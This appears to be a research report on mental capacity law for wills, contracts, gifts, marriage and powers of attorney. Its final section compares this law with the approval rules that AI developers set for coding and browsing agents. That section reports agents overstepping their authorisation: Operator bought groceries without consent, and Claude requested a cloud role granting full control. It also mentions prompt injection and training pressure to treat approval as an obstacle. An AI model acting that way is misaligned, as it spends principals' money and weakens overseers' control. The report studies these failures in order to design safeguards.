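The government has not decided. In *Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will*, the courts minister Sarah Sackman welcomed the report on the day it appeared. Four months later, Davies-Jones (2025) promised next steps "in the near future" in *Wills*, a written answer to Parliament. The deadline for a full response passed in May 2026. On 30 June Sackman told the House of Commons that the government would take its time and respond "in due course". She mentioned electronic wills and predatory marriage, but not capacity. According to a Law Society speaker whose account was reported by Today's Wills and Probate, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, left out wills reform, and no draft bill was expected in the short term. Judges therefore continue to use the 1870 test.

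### Article 12 of the UN disability convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities dates from 2006, and the United Kingdom ratified it in 2009. Article 12 gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. *General comment No. 1 (2014)* sets out how the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets this article. The committee's interpretation is influential but does not bind governments.

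The committee distinguishes mental capacity, a person's ability to make decisions, from legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and to act in law, for example by signing a contract. English law makes legal capacity depend on mental capacity. The committee says an impairment "must never be grounds for denying legal capacity".

The committee rejects three ways of deciding whether someone has legal capacity. The first relies on a diagnosis and the second on how unwise the decision looks, and the 2005 Act already rules out using either alone. The third, used in the Act and in most cases since *Banks*, depends on whether the person can understand and weigh the information. The committee objects that courts apply this test in a way that discriminates against disabled people. It also objects that people who fail the test lose a basic right on the assumption that an assessor can see accurately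 into their minds.

The first objection has some force in England. Edith's roofer may understand his own will no better than she understands hers, but nobody will test him unless he shows signs of illness. Evidence also supports the second objection. The experts disagreed about Dr Leonard's capacity, and the certificate provider in *The Public Guardian v RI* was wrong. But judges have to reconstruct states of mind in many disputes, including those over undue influence, so the difficulty of doing so does not by itself justify abolishing capacity tests.

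The committee wants governments to replace these tests with support. Edith might choose a friend to explain the gift of her house in plain words, go through the alternatives with her and help her tell the solicitor what she wants. Her right to this help should not depend on the result of an assessment. If real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on what they think is good for the person.

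Some critics apply this reasoning to wills. The Australian law firm Bartier Perry's *Madness, mobility and modernisation* reports their argument that the doctrine of testamentary capacity discriminates against people with dementia and should be replaced by supported decision-making or abolished. In 2017, the Bar Council opposed even a limited scheme of supported will-making. It argued that some solicitors already support testators well, and that a testator is better off with one of them than with a supporter who has no legal training.

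### The objection about exploitation

If a signature is valid even if the signer didn't understand the document, a dishonest relative has less to fear, and that relative may also be the person supporting the signer. For example, Philip stood to gain from Jeanne MacDougall's 2011 will, and he had probably written the script that reminded her what to ask for.

The committee replies that anyone can be subject to undue influence, although people who rely on others for support are at greater risk. The law should therefore look for fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation in the relationship, and let others challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. Any protection must also leave people free to take risks and make mistakes.

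English cases support this reply surprisingly well. Undue influence was enough to undo the gift in *Kicks v Leigh* and would have been enough in *MacDougall*. Under *Hart v O'Connor*, impaired people are already bound by contracts with anyone who had no reason to suspect the impairment.

The reply is weaker where nobody has behaved badly. Grace Ortelere understood her pension options, and no one had frightened or deceived her, but according to her psychiatrist she was too ill to decide. The committee's approach would probably let her choice stand as a mistake she was entitled to make. That respects her only if the choice was really hers; otherwise it abandons her. A court cannot tell which without considering how illness affected her mind.

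Support also has limits. The mother in *Re Beaney* could not have understood that she was giving her house away, however patiently anyone explained it. Someone would have had to decide when to stop explaining and interpret her wishes for her instead. The Bar Council makes a similar point about wills, calling it far too broad to assume that people without capacity can take part in the process.

### Peru, Colombia and Spain

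Three countries have rewritten their laws in line with the committee's approach. Peru's Legislative Decree 1384 of 2018 gave disabled adults full capacity to act, whether or not they use support, and ended guardianship based on disability. People can name supporters before a notary or a judge. A judge may choose supporters for someone only in exceptional cases, when the person cannot express their wishes even after real efforts to communicate. The decree still restricts the capacity of people in a coma who had not named a supporter, and it kept older restrictions on habitual drunkards and spendthrifts.

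Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 also presumes that disabled adults have legal capacity and bans new guardianship orders. A person can make a support agreement lasting up to five years. A notary handling the agreement must first interview the person separately and check that it reflects their wishes. Once an agreement covers a type of transaction, the person must use the support, or the transaction is voidable. If Edith had such an agreement for selling property and sold her house without the support, the sale could be challenged even if she had fully understood it. The court would ask whether she had used the agreed support, which is much easier to prove than what she understood.

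Spain's Law 8/2021 abolished court declarations of incapacity but kept a test of understanding for wills. Under the old Civil Code, if a court had declared someone incapable without ruling on wills, a notary needed two doctors to vouch for their capacity before accepting their will. Now the notary decides whether a disabled person can understand and express what the will does, and must help them reason through their decision and communicate it. Spanish law still allows a notary to refuse a will for lack of understanding, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's position. But the notary tests understanding before the testator signs, when a better explanation can still help them understand.

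Spain also protects testators by limiting who can benefit. A gift by will from a care-home resident to the home's owners or staff is void, and other paid carers can inherit only under a will made openly before a notary. These rules do not require anyone to assess the testator's mind. England could copy the limits on carers more easily than the notary's role, because an English will needs only two witnesses, and many people make one without professional help.

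Spain's rules on contracts come close to English law in protecting the other party. If someone who has formal support signs a contract without it when they need it, they can have the contract annulled. Their supporter can have it annulled only if the other party knew about the support arrangements or took unfair advantage of the disability.

The three statutes show that a legal system can do without general findings of incapacity, but not whether exploitation has risen or fallen. Measuring that would take figures on disputed wills and contracts from before and after each reform. Judges still have to decide the hardest cases under these laws. In September 2021, days after the Spanish law took effect, Spain's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man with a hoarding disorder who filled his home with rubbish and refused all help. The court ordered support against his stated wishes, including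 the cleaning of his home. It reasoned that his disorder prevented him from seeing his own decline, and that it would be cruel to leave him in that state out of respect for his refusal.

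## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In every case so far, the court asked whether someone could understand a particular act, and a diagnosis alone never settled the question. Judges disagree about which acts require the most understanding. California's Court of Appeal ranks contracts highest, while a much-cited Ontario judgment ranks wills highest.

### The five acts compared

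The table gives the main rules in England and Wales.

| Act | What the person must be able to understand | Who loses by a mistake | Ways to undo it | Other safeguards | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will | What the will does, roughly what they own, and who has a claim on them; illness must not shape the gifts | Heirs, after the testator's death | The testator can revoke it while they have capacity; a court can declare it void after death | Two witnesses; knowledge and approval; undue influence, if the challenger proves coercion | Whoever relies on the will must prove capacity, but a properly signed and rational will puts the challenger to work first |
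| Contract | What the document broadly does, including any wider transaction it carries out | The signer, or the other party if a court cancels it | Cancellation, if the other party knew or ought to have known of the incapacity | Undue influence; a judge's approval for some settlements | Whoever wants to escape must prove both the incapacity and the other party's knowledge |
| Lifetime gift | For a small gift, little more than the gift itself; for a large one, also their property, their future needs and other people's claims | The giver at once, and heirs later | A court can set it aside, unless an innocent buyer now owns the property | Undue influence, which a court may presume | The challenger, though real doubt obliges the recipient to produce evidence |
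| Marriage | What marriage is and the duties that normally go with it; perhaps that it revokes a will | The person who marries, and heirs under an earlier will | Annulment, normally within three years, or divorce; neither revives the will | Forced marriage protection orders | Whoever alleges incapacity |
| Lasting power of attorney | Who will control what, when, and that the power outlasts their capacity | The principal | The principal can revoke it while they have capacity | A certificate provider; registration; limits on gifts | Whoever alleges incapacity |

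A low capacity threshold does less harm where another rule covers the harmful decisions it lets through. In *La Selva v La Selva* (2025), a New South Wales case, an elderly woman transferred more than $1.3 million to her son in the last year of her life. The court undid the transactions even though, as Mondaq's *Elder Wealth Transfers and the Court's Watchful Eye* reports, she still had the capacity to manage her affairs.

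Angelina Spina, aged 86 and living in a nursing home, borrowed $400,000 with her son Michael for his benefit. She mortgaged her only asset to secure the loan and received no independent legal advice. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Powers of Attorney* describes how the New South Wales Court of Appeal set the loan aside in 2009. The lender had ignored its own operations manual. One of the judges added that a state statute on unjust contracts can help a weaker party even if the other side didn't know the relevant circumstances, which goes further than *Hart v O'Connor*. But Mrs Spina had lost at trial and died before the appeal.

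### The Canadian ranking

In *Calvert v Calvert* (1997), an Ontario judge had to decide whether Mrs Calvert could choose to separate and divorce, even though she may have been unable to instruct a lawyer. The judge held that she could, and ranked several acts by the understanding they require. Disinherited's *Mental Capacity Required to Marry and Separate Incorrect*, a legal blog post, reproduces the passage. From lowest to highest, the order is:

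1. separating from a spouse, for which a person needs to know whom they do or do not want to live with;
2. marrying or divorcing;
3. instructing a lawyer, which involves financial and legal issues; and
4. making a will.

The judge gave no argument for putting wills at the top, writing only that "it has been said" and citing *Park*. Mrs Calvert's history fits this order badly. In August 1994, a Mr Birnbaum would have taken her instructions for a will if a doctor had not doubted her ability to instruct a lawyer, which ranks below making a will.

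British Columbia's Court of Appeal adopted the ranking in *Wolfman-Stotland v Stotland* (2011). According to HHLaw, the spouses were 92 and 93 and had been married for 55 years. Mrs Stotland had mild to moderate cognitive impairment and could not manage her finances. She wanted a declaration that the couple had no prospect of reconciliation, which would divide their property interests. Her only complaint about her husband was that he fell asleep at bingo, and she wrongly feared that his nephew would inherit her assets.

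A doctor found that Lillian Wolfman-Stotland could instruct a lawyer about the financial side of her divorce but could not form the intention to live apart from her husband. The court held that anyone who could give those instructions could also form that intention, because separation requires the least understanding of all. She won, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear her husband's appeal (*Hyman Stotland v. Lillian Wolfman-Stotland*, 2011).

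That reasoning assumes that anyone who passes a harder test must also pass the easier ones. *Calvert* had used the ranking more cautiously. Someone who fails a hard test may still pass an easier one. It is riskier to infer that someone who passes the hard test would also pass the easier one, because the tests concern different subjects. Mrs Stotland might have understood a proposal to divide two bank accounts and still have been confused about why she was leaving. Her doctor had reported much the same, and the court used the ranking to set that finding aside. In *Greenway*, the California court likewise treated Lyle's powers of attorney as evidence that he could decide to divorce, but it also had his own testimony about the marriage.

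The Canadian approach also treats delusions differently from *Banks*. In an earlier British Columbia case, *AB v CD* (2009), a husband wanted a medical examination to show that a delusional disorder lay behind his wife's wish to separate. He had conceded that she could manage her affairs and instruct a lawyer, and York University's *Intention and Incapacity to Live Separate and Apart in CD v AB* (2009) explains that these admissions decided the appeal. The court held that a delusion may contribute to the decision to separate without removing the capacity to make it. Under *Banks*, a delusion that produced a gift in a will would invalidate the gift. Someone who falsely believes that her husband is plotting against her may therefore have the capacity to separate from him but not to disinherit him.

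Some Canadian courts and legal writers reject the hierarchy. Clough and Larsen, in *The (Not So) Simple Contract*, cite a line of Ontario cases, including *Covello v Sturino* (2007), which hold that there is no hierarchy and that different decisions call for different criteria. An article by Whaley and others calls the hierarchy a myth. British Columbia judges have continued to quote the hierarchy, and Disinherited's *Mental Capacity Required to Live Apart from Spouse is Low* gives an example from 2013.

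### How far the rankings really conflict

Much of the conflict with California disappears once we specify the documents involved. *Calvert* compared wills with separation, marriage, divorce and instructing a lawyer, not with ordinary commercial contracts. The judge in *Park* who ranked wills above marriage was thinking of a complicated will by someone who had suddenly come into money. Clough and Larsen quote another passage from the same case suggesting that a man who could not make even a simple will would hardly be fit to marry. So *Park* puts only the complicated will far above marriage.

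California's courts have mostly had simple wills in mind when calling the threshold for wills low. John Banks's will, which left everything to his niece, was much easier to understand than the arbitration agreement Cornelio Heyres signed in his care home. That supports ranking wills below contracts, as California does. But Dr Leonard's will was much harder to understand than Edith's agreement with her roofer, which supports the opposite Canadian ranking.

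Even when two documents are similarly difficult, it may be impossible to say which has the higher capacity threshold. Suppose Edith could either leave her house to her daughter by will or sell it to her at a fair price. To make the will, she has to be able to consider her son's claim. To make the sale, she can ignore her son, but she has to understand the price and that she will need somewhere else to live. Each requires something the other doesn't, so a woman who remembers her children well but has lost her grasp of money might manage only the will, while one with the opposite impairment might manage only the sale.

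In *Farnum v Silvano* (1989), the Massachusetts Appeals Court gave a different reason for setting a higher threshold for contracts than for wills. A person can make a will during a lucid interval, but a contract needs more than a "transient surge of lucidity", because the signer must understand its significance and consequences. This reasoning fits continuing obligations better than contracts in general, since a sale completed in an afternoon does not obviously need a longer period of clarity than a will.

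The legal systems differ in two ways. English judges require more understanding for a complicated will, as Dr Leonard's case showed, whereas California applies the same test to every will, according to Rushing. The systems also have opposing rules on proof. The Law Council of Australia's *Best Practice Guide for Legal Practitioners on Assessing Mental Capacity* (2023) says that the law presumes capacity for every legal act except making a will. The burden of proof for wills works much as it does in England.

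The burden of proof can reverse the outcome for the same person. If Edith can no longer manage her money and the medical evidence is evenly balanced, in California her contract fails and her will stands. In Australia her contract would stand, because the person attacking it has not proved incapacity, and her will would fail, because the person defending it has not proved capacity. The Law Council adds that judges dislike deciding capacity on a presumption and look closely at the facts instead, so such cases should be rare, although they are where a ranking would be most useful.

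Australian lawyers do not follow either ranking consistently. A 2018 guide from the Law Society of NSW says that a person who lacks the capacity to contract may still be able to make a will, as in California. It also says that a power of attorney requires at least as much capacity as a will, which is hard to reconcile with the four simple points in *Re K*.

### Harder material or higher stakes

One explanation of the varying thresholds is that the law always tests the same ability, but some acts are harder to understand. Mr Justice Lindsay took this view in *Scott v Scott* (2012), a New South Wales case about a power of attorney. In a passage that appears in Legal Consolidated's *Am I sound mind enough to sign a legal document or a Will?*, he said courts ask whether the person had the "capacity to do, or to refrain from doing, the particular thing under review", and do not literally apply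 different standards to different transactions.

On this account, everyone has to understand the decision they are making, and some decisions are harder to understand than others. This explains why Jeanne MacDougall could change an executor when her dementia was too advanced for larger decisions, and why Robert Lintz's elaborate trust needed more capacity than Wayne Andersen's amendments.

The rival explanation is that courts require more understanding when more is at stake. When an act is both complicated and dangerous, either explanation could account for a high threshold. A gift of a house is a better test because it is simple but serious. Edith can describe it in one sentence: her daughter will own the house, and Edith will get nothing for it. A gift of £50 to a neighbour is just as simple, so if difficulty alone set the threshold, the two gifts should need about the same understanding.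 But under the scale in *Re Beaney*, the gift of the house requires more.

The stakes help decide which facts count as relevant information, and the court then tests the same ability against a longer or shorter list of facts. A defender of Lindsay's view could reply that the gift of the house is harder to understand, because Edith has to think about care-home fees, her son's inheritance and where she will live. That is true, but the £50 gift also reduces what she can spend on care and what her son will inherit. Nobody asks whether she has considered those effects, because they are too small to matter.

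Lindsay's guidance allows for this. In the Queensland case about the bakery owner Harvey Marrable, Martin quotes a list of circumstances that Lindsay thought relevant to a power of attorney, including who the attorney is, how the document came to exist, and how far its use might affect the principal's person or property. The last item is a measure of the stakes. Lindsay also warned judges against turning useful remarks from similar cases into general rules, which is a fair criticism of what later courts did with *Calvert*.

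Higher stakes can also lead a court to demand a firmer grasp of the same facts. Suppose Edith can follow every consequence of giving away the house, but only slowly and with prompting. Lindsay's approach would let the gift stand if she can hold those consequences in mind long enough to choose. A court that required a firmer grasp when the stakes were higher might not. The English cases give more support to lengthening the list of things a person must understand than to requiring a firmer grasp of each. In *MacDougall*, the judge spoke of "a fairly high degree of understanding" but explained it by listing what Jeanne had to understand.

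Neither explanation covers every case. Marriage has major consequences but a low threshold, so the threshold can't depend on the stakes alone. Naming a new life-insurance beneficiary is easy to understand and costs the owner nothing while they live, yet California applied its demanding test to Wayne Andersen's change of beneficiary. That result followed from the wording of a statute, and it seems better to call it an anomaly than to look for a principle behind it.

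### A model of the two mistakes

The low threshold for marriage makes more sense if we also count the harm of refusing to let someone marry. A simple model, created for this report and not drawn from any case or statute, shows how.

Let *p* be the chance that the person would choose the act if they fully understood it. Call the act sound if they would, and unsound if they would not. Let *H* be the loss if an unsound act stands, and *L* the loss if someone blocks a sound one. Letting the act stand has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Blocking it has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Letting it stand is therefore better when:

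*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

Suppose losing the house by mistake would be nine times as bad for Edith as being unable to give it away when she really wanted to. Then *H* is 9, *L* is 1 and the bar is 9/10, or 0.9. If a court could later undo half the harm, *H* would fall to 4.5 and the bar to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

Being able to undo harm lowers the bar surprisingly little. A court would have to be able to undo eight-ninths of the harm to bring the bar down to 0.5. The right to reverse an act is also worth less than it seems if nobody uses it in time. Jeanne MacDougall's gift was voidable from the day she signed, but a judge did not rule that it was until six years after her death.

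For marriage, *L* is also large. If a mistaken marriage and a wrongly prevented one are equally bad, say 9 each, the bar is 0.5, even though the stakes are higher than for the gift. The bar depends only on the ratio between the two losses. A bar that rose with the stakes alone would stop many people with learning disabilities from marrying.

The model also clarifies some of the reasons judges have given. When a court cancels a contract, the other party's losses belong in *L*, so they lower the capacity threshold. If a will could harm only its maker, *H* would be zero and every will should stand, however confused the testator. No court accepts that, so judges must be giving some weight to the heirs, or to what the testator would have wanted when well.

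Courts do not calculate any of this, and they would be unwise to start. Nobody can put a reliable number on the loss of a marriage. The model also differs from the legal test, because capacity depends on whether Edith can understand the gift, while *p* is a guess about what she would choose if she did. A judge who tried to estimate *p* would soon be asking whether the gift was sensible, but an unwise decision does not prove incapacity.

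The standard of proof does not rise with *H* either. In the case of the 87-year-old barrister and his solicitors' bill, the firm argued that anyone alleging incapacity faced a "high burden of proof". 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report July 2025 Property and Affairs* (2025) quotes the judge's answer that the standard is the ordinary balance of probabilities. A model jury instruction from the UNC School of Government uses the equivalent American phrase, the "greater weight of the evidence". If a judge thinks it 60% likely that Edith could understand the gift of her house, the gift passes the capacity test, just as a gift of £50 would, although she has more to understand when giving away the house.

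When courts look for stronger evidence, they usually expect it from the person challenging the act. Martin applied the civil standard in Queensland but said that a judge weighing evidence of incapacity should bear in mind how serious that finding is. British Columbia seems to go further for marriage. Clough and Larsen quote a 1994 judgment that requires more than a "mere" preponderance of evidence to set a marriage aside. In the model's terms, these judges are giving weight to *L*, the harm of wrongly taking a decision away from someone.

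### How far assessors agree

No one could measure a real person's capacity precisely enough to distinguish a threshold of 0.9 from one of 0.82. Assessors often disagree on the simpler question of whether someone has capacity at all. Most of the research concerns consent to medical treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about wills and contracts.

In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients admitted to acute medical wards* (2009), Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues studied 195 consecutive patients at a Swiss university hospital. Of these, 38 plainly could not consent because they were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist judged that another 14 lacked capacity. The researchers then compared the psychiatrist's opinion with the ward clinicians' opinions and the results of a capacity questionnaire.

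Experienced clinicians identified 8 of the 14 patients (57.1%) whom the psychiatrist considered incapable, and the questionnaire identified 5 (35.7%). Both did much better with patients whom the psychiatrist considered capable. The clinicians matched the psychiatrist's judgment in 96.5% of those cases, and the questionnaire matched it in 91.6%.

These figures can make agreement look better than it was. If the percentages refer to the 157 patients who were not obviously incapable, the experienced clinicians agreed with the psychiatrist on 93% of them, but a doctor who declared all 157 capable without meeting them would have agreed on 91%. The 8 out of 14 is the useful figure, though it is imprecise because there were so few patients. The psychiatrist may also have been wrong about some of them, and there was no independent way to check.

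Dementia makes it harder for doctors to agree about capacity. *Research involving subjects with Alzheimer's disease in Italy*, which reviews earlier studies, notes that doctors often disagree about patients with mild to moderate dementia. Most of the disputed wills and gifts in the cases were made by people at that stage, because few solicitors would take instructions from someone whose dementia was obviously severe. *Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Early-Stage Alzheimer Patients* attributes much of the variation in doctors' judgments to the lack of a standard procedure, which leaves each doctor to decide what counts as capacity.

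That suggests assessors can disagree either because they view the patient differently or because they are testing for different things. DMM's two assessors, Farmer and Series, were testing for different things. Naming the exact legal standard ought to remove that kind of disagreement, but it would help less in *Leonard*, where the experts had to infer a dead man's state of mind from old records.

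There is little direct evidence on whether naming a standard helps. A legal standard cannot improve agreement if assessors ignore it, and many seem to. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of past hospital assessments, found that fewer than 15% reported the proper legal criteria. Most used arbitrary criteria or none, and practice improved only slightly after the Mental Capacity Act 2005 came into force. The paper also cites research showing that assessors can reach reliable results when they combine a clinical interview with a structured tool.

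The four abilities in the Act are also very general. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, a study of court judgments, starts from uncertainty about how to apply such broad criteria to real people. Assessors need to know what "understand" means and what the person has to understand.

Experts can agree on what a person should understand before making a well-defined decision. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR for monoclonal anti–beta-amyloid antibodies*, asked 21 specialists what patients should understand before agreeing to a type of drug for Alzheimer's disease. After two rounds of questions, the panel agreed on 85% of the treatment's proposed features, 90% of its benefits and 88% of its risks. Specialists who agree on this list could still disagree about whether a given patient understands it. The paper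 also reports that only 4% of psychiatrists use structured tools like the MacCAT-T.

A side project of *Project DECIDE II*, a randomised trial of support for advance care decisions in dementia, addresses the question more directly. In one of its two sub-studies, nursing staff, doctors and psychotherapists will read the legal criteria for consent and then judge the same written case of a person with mild dementia. Because participants see the criteria first, the results should show how well people agree when they have a stated standard, but not how much the standard improves that agreement.

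Deciding what a person needs to understand is also easier in medicine than in property law. Once experts have settled what patients need to know about a drug, doctors can use the same list for everyone offered it. A solicitor has to draw up a new list for each large gift, because the relevant facts depend on what the giver owns, what they may need and who else has a claim.

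## Approval rules for AI agents and what capacity law suggests for them

Like an attorney under a power of attorney, an AI agent with access to a bank account handles someone else's property, and its principal cannot watch every step. An approval rule specifies whether a human must approve an action before the agent takes it, who that human is and how they approve.

The main AI developers publish their own approval rules, which sort actions mostly by type. Under capacity law, the threshold also depends on how much of a person's property is at stake. The comparison and the lessons below are this report's own inferences.

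### What coding agents do without asking

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read files, edit them and run commands inside its workspace without asking. The workspace is normally the folder the user has opened. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex needs approval to edit files anywhere else or to run commands that use the internet. It always needs approval for actions that a connected app labels as destructive.

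Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August, new sessions on several paid plans would default to auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions in place of the user. Claude can mostly read files and edit the project folder without this review. Anthropic lists what the classifier blocks by default, including mass deletion from cloud storage, changes to live systems and giving anyone new access rights. The classifier also blocks Claude from launching another agent that would run without human approval.

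The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a "force push" can overwrite other people's work on a shared branch of a project, so the user has to name the branch as well as telling Claude "you can force-push". The approval normally covers one action. Courts similarly assess a person's capacity for a particular act at a particular time.

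Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for a review before publishing anything. The limit lasts until the user lifts it, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened. But the software shortens long conversations and can lose the message that set the limit, so Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write the limit into their settings.

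### What browsing agents ask about and what they refuse

Browsing agents click and type on websites, often while the user is signed in. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and OpenAI's *Computer use*. OpenAI's document is advice to companies that build agents with its tools, so it does not show how ChatGPT behaves.

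| | Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | Google: auto browse | OpenAI: advice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not do it | Purchases, financial trades, new accounts, permanent deletion | Tasks that break Google's policy on prohibited uses | Anything outside the developer's list of allowed sites and actions |
| The user takes over | | The last step of a payment, accepting terms of service, creating an account | The last step of changing a password, getting past a browser's security warning |
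| The agent asks first | Changing permission settings, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information | Sending messages, submitting forms, opening sites with sensitive financial or health data | Financial transactions, deleting data, changing account permissions, sending messages, medical-care actions |
| Earlier permission can be enough | Most actions on a site the user has chosen to "always allow" | Signing in with a saved password | Signing in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files |

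Anthropic's guide prohibits purchases by the agent, Google may hand the last step to the user, and OpenAI advises developers to ask for confirmation. Anthropic's prohibition is not entirely consistent with its product page, *Claude in Chrome*, which says purchases "wait for you", suggesting that Claude could make them after approval.

None of these lists includes an amount of money, so a £3 purchase falls into the same class as a £3,000 one. Some of the rankings are also odd. Claude in Chrome may not buy a £3 item even with the user's consent, but it may change permission settings with explicit permission. OpenAI puts changing account permissions in the same class as unsubscribing from notifications.

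OpenAI's advice on timing is more careful. It tells developers to let the agent finish the safe part of a task and ask for approval immediately before the risky step, when the details are known. Neither the agent's own request to act nor an instruction it finds on a web page counts as permission. The rule about web pages guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or email to make the agent act against its user.

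### Payments

A rule that an agent must ask for confirmation can fail, as it did with OpenAI's Operator. This early agent was supposed to ask before buying anything, but when a user asked it to compare grocery prices, it spent $31.43 on a delivery without consent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. AARP reports that the order was for a dozen eggs. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked before purchases, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. That product is no longer available either, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

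Google still warns that auto browse might complete a purchase without permission. It tells users they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, so they bear the risk that the agent will fail to ask for approval.

An article in Fortune (2026) proposes a check that does not depend on the agent. The agent's provider would digitally sign a record of what the user has authorised, and the retailer would compare each purchase with that record at checkout. A user's ban on buying would stop the sale even if the agent had wider access to the account. A bank transfer could require fresh confirmation. If the agent passed its authority to another agent, the second agent would have to stay within the original limit.

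This would have stopped the egg order if the signed record showed a price comparison and no permission to buy. It would also require more of the retailer than the Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires of a buyer or bank, which can usually rely on a notarised power of attorney that it accepts in good faith. Retailers may not welcome the extra work, but they are in a good position to do it because they see the price and the order before payment.

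### How carefully people approve

Approval protects the principal only if they read what they approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired of reviewing or lack the expertise. A sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had also told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets it run almost any Python program.

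Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99% of requests (713 of 720) in an illustrative sample from the company's own use.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier missed only 6 of the commands that the testers rejected, so if the testers had checked everything it allowed, the two together would have caught 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

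The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after at least 50 prompts.

Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a real owner. Most people also find a bank transfer easier to read than a computer command. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to these factors, because the same kind of tester did worse after more prompts.

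Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

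Users pay more attention to plans than to single actions. When Claude Code asks for approval, they reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions. Some users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but they must at least have considered the plan to do that.

People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, says new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber reports that the share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. Past success is a reasonable ground for trusting an agent with similar tasks, but it is weak evidence about a different one. An agent that has paid 200 bills correctly has not shown that it understands pensions. The British Columbia court relied on similarly weak evidence when it treated Mrs Stotland's ability to instruct a lawyer as proof that she could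 decide to separate.

### What capacity law would add

Under *Re Beaney*, a gift requires more understanding as it takes a larger share of the giver's property. A fixed cash limit on an AI agent doesn't account for the share of the principal's money being spent. A payment of £1,000 is minor for someone with £100,000 but could be ruinous for someone with £1,200.

The rule also needs to be based on how much of the principal's property is available to spend. Suppose an agent moved £12,000 of Edith's £15,000 savings. That is less than 4% of everything she owns, because most of her wealth is in her house, but 80% of the money she could use next month. Jeanne MacDougall's case supports looking at both figures, since the judge required her to be able to understand her future needs as well as the value of her gift.

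Requests to approve larger acts should include more information. OpenAI advises that a request for confirmation should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will carry it out. That is enough for a £40 purchase. Before a transfer of most of their savings, the principal should also see how much they will have left, whether they can get the money back, and which known expenses they will have to meet in the meantime. English judges similarly require a person to be able to understand more when the stakes are higher.

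**Small actions that add up.** Someone can give away five houses one at a time, and an agent can empty an account through payments that each look trivial. An approval rule therefore needs to limit the total paid over a week or month as well as each payment. The same problem can arise within a single approval because, as OpenAI points out, one script can perform many actions. A user who approves one script may be approving sixty transfers, so the request should state their combined effect.

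A rule can count actions together without requiring the agent to ask about each one. OpenAI lets an agent group several imminent, well-defined actions into one confirmation, but not vague future steps. A principal could also approve a detailed plan and then give a simple confirmation at the end, as Georgina Compton did in *Parker v Felgate*. This works only if the final actions match the plan. Ms Compton could not have checked that, but software can compare the two and stop if they differ.

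**Widening an agent's authority.** A mistaken purchase costs the principal one sum, but mistakenly giving an agent more access can lead to any number of purchases. A sensible rule would require at least as much approval for granting access as for the most serious action that access makes possible.

Anthropic describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. The difference is roughly that between permission to read one bank statement and a general power of attorney. Under *Re K*, the principal must understand that a general power gives complete control.

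The coding agents already face stricter limits on changing their own permissions than on editing other files. Codex normally cannot edit the folder in its workspace that holds its project settings, though it can edit the files around it. Claude Code's classifier blocks Claude from typing into its own control window, where it could change its permissions.

A broad instruction such as "look after my finances" should not authorize an AI agent to do everything it technically can. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires express words before a human agent may make gifts, change a beneficiary or delegate their authority. English law goes further. If a person lacks the capacity to decide whether to marry or how to vote, nobody else may decide for them.

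These acts may be easy for an agent. It could type a new password, for example, but OpenAI advises leaving the last step to the user. OpenAI puts medical-care actions in a less strict class, where the agent can act once the user confirms. That may be right for booking an appointment, but it is too weak for refusing life-sustaining treatment, which an English attorney can do only with the principal's express authorisation.

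**An independent explanation.** When Jeanne MacDougall gave away her house at 21 Avenue Crescent, her solicitor was also acting for the relatives who would receive it. Trębacz and colleagues identify a related problem in AI agents, though it comes from training rather than the prospect of gaining property. Developers train the main agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat the need for approval as another obstacle. The researchers therefore give the decision to a separate agent with the narrower job of reviewing the proposed action.

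Separation also helps when the agent has made an honest mistake. An agent that has confused two accounts will confidently describe the wrong one, and the principal will have no reason to doubt it. For a large transfer, the account name, payee and balance should come directly from the bank.

### An agent that runs a household's money

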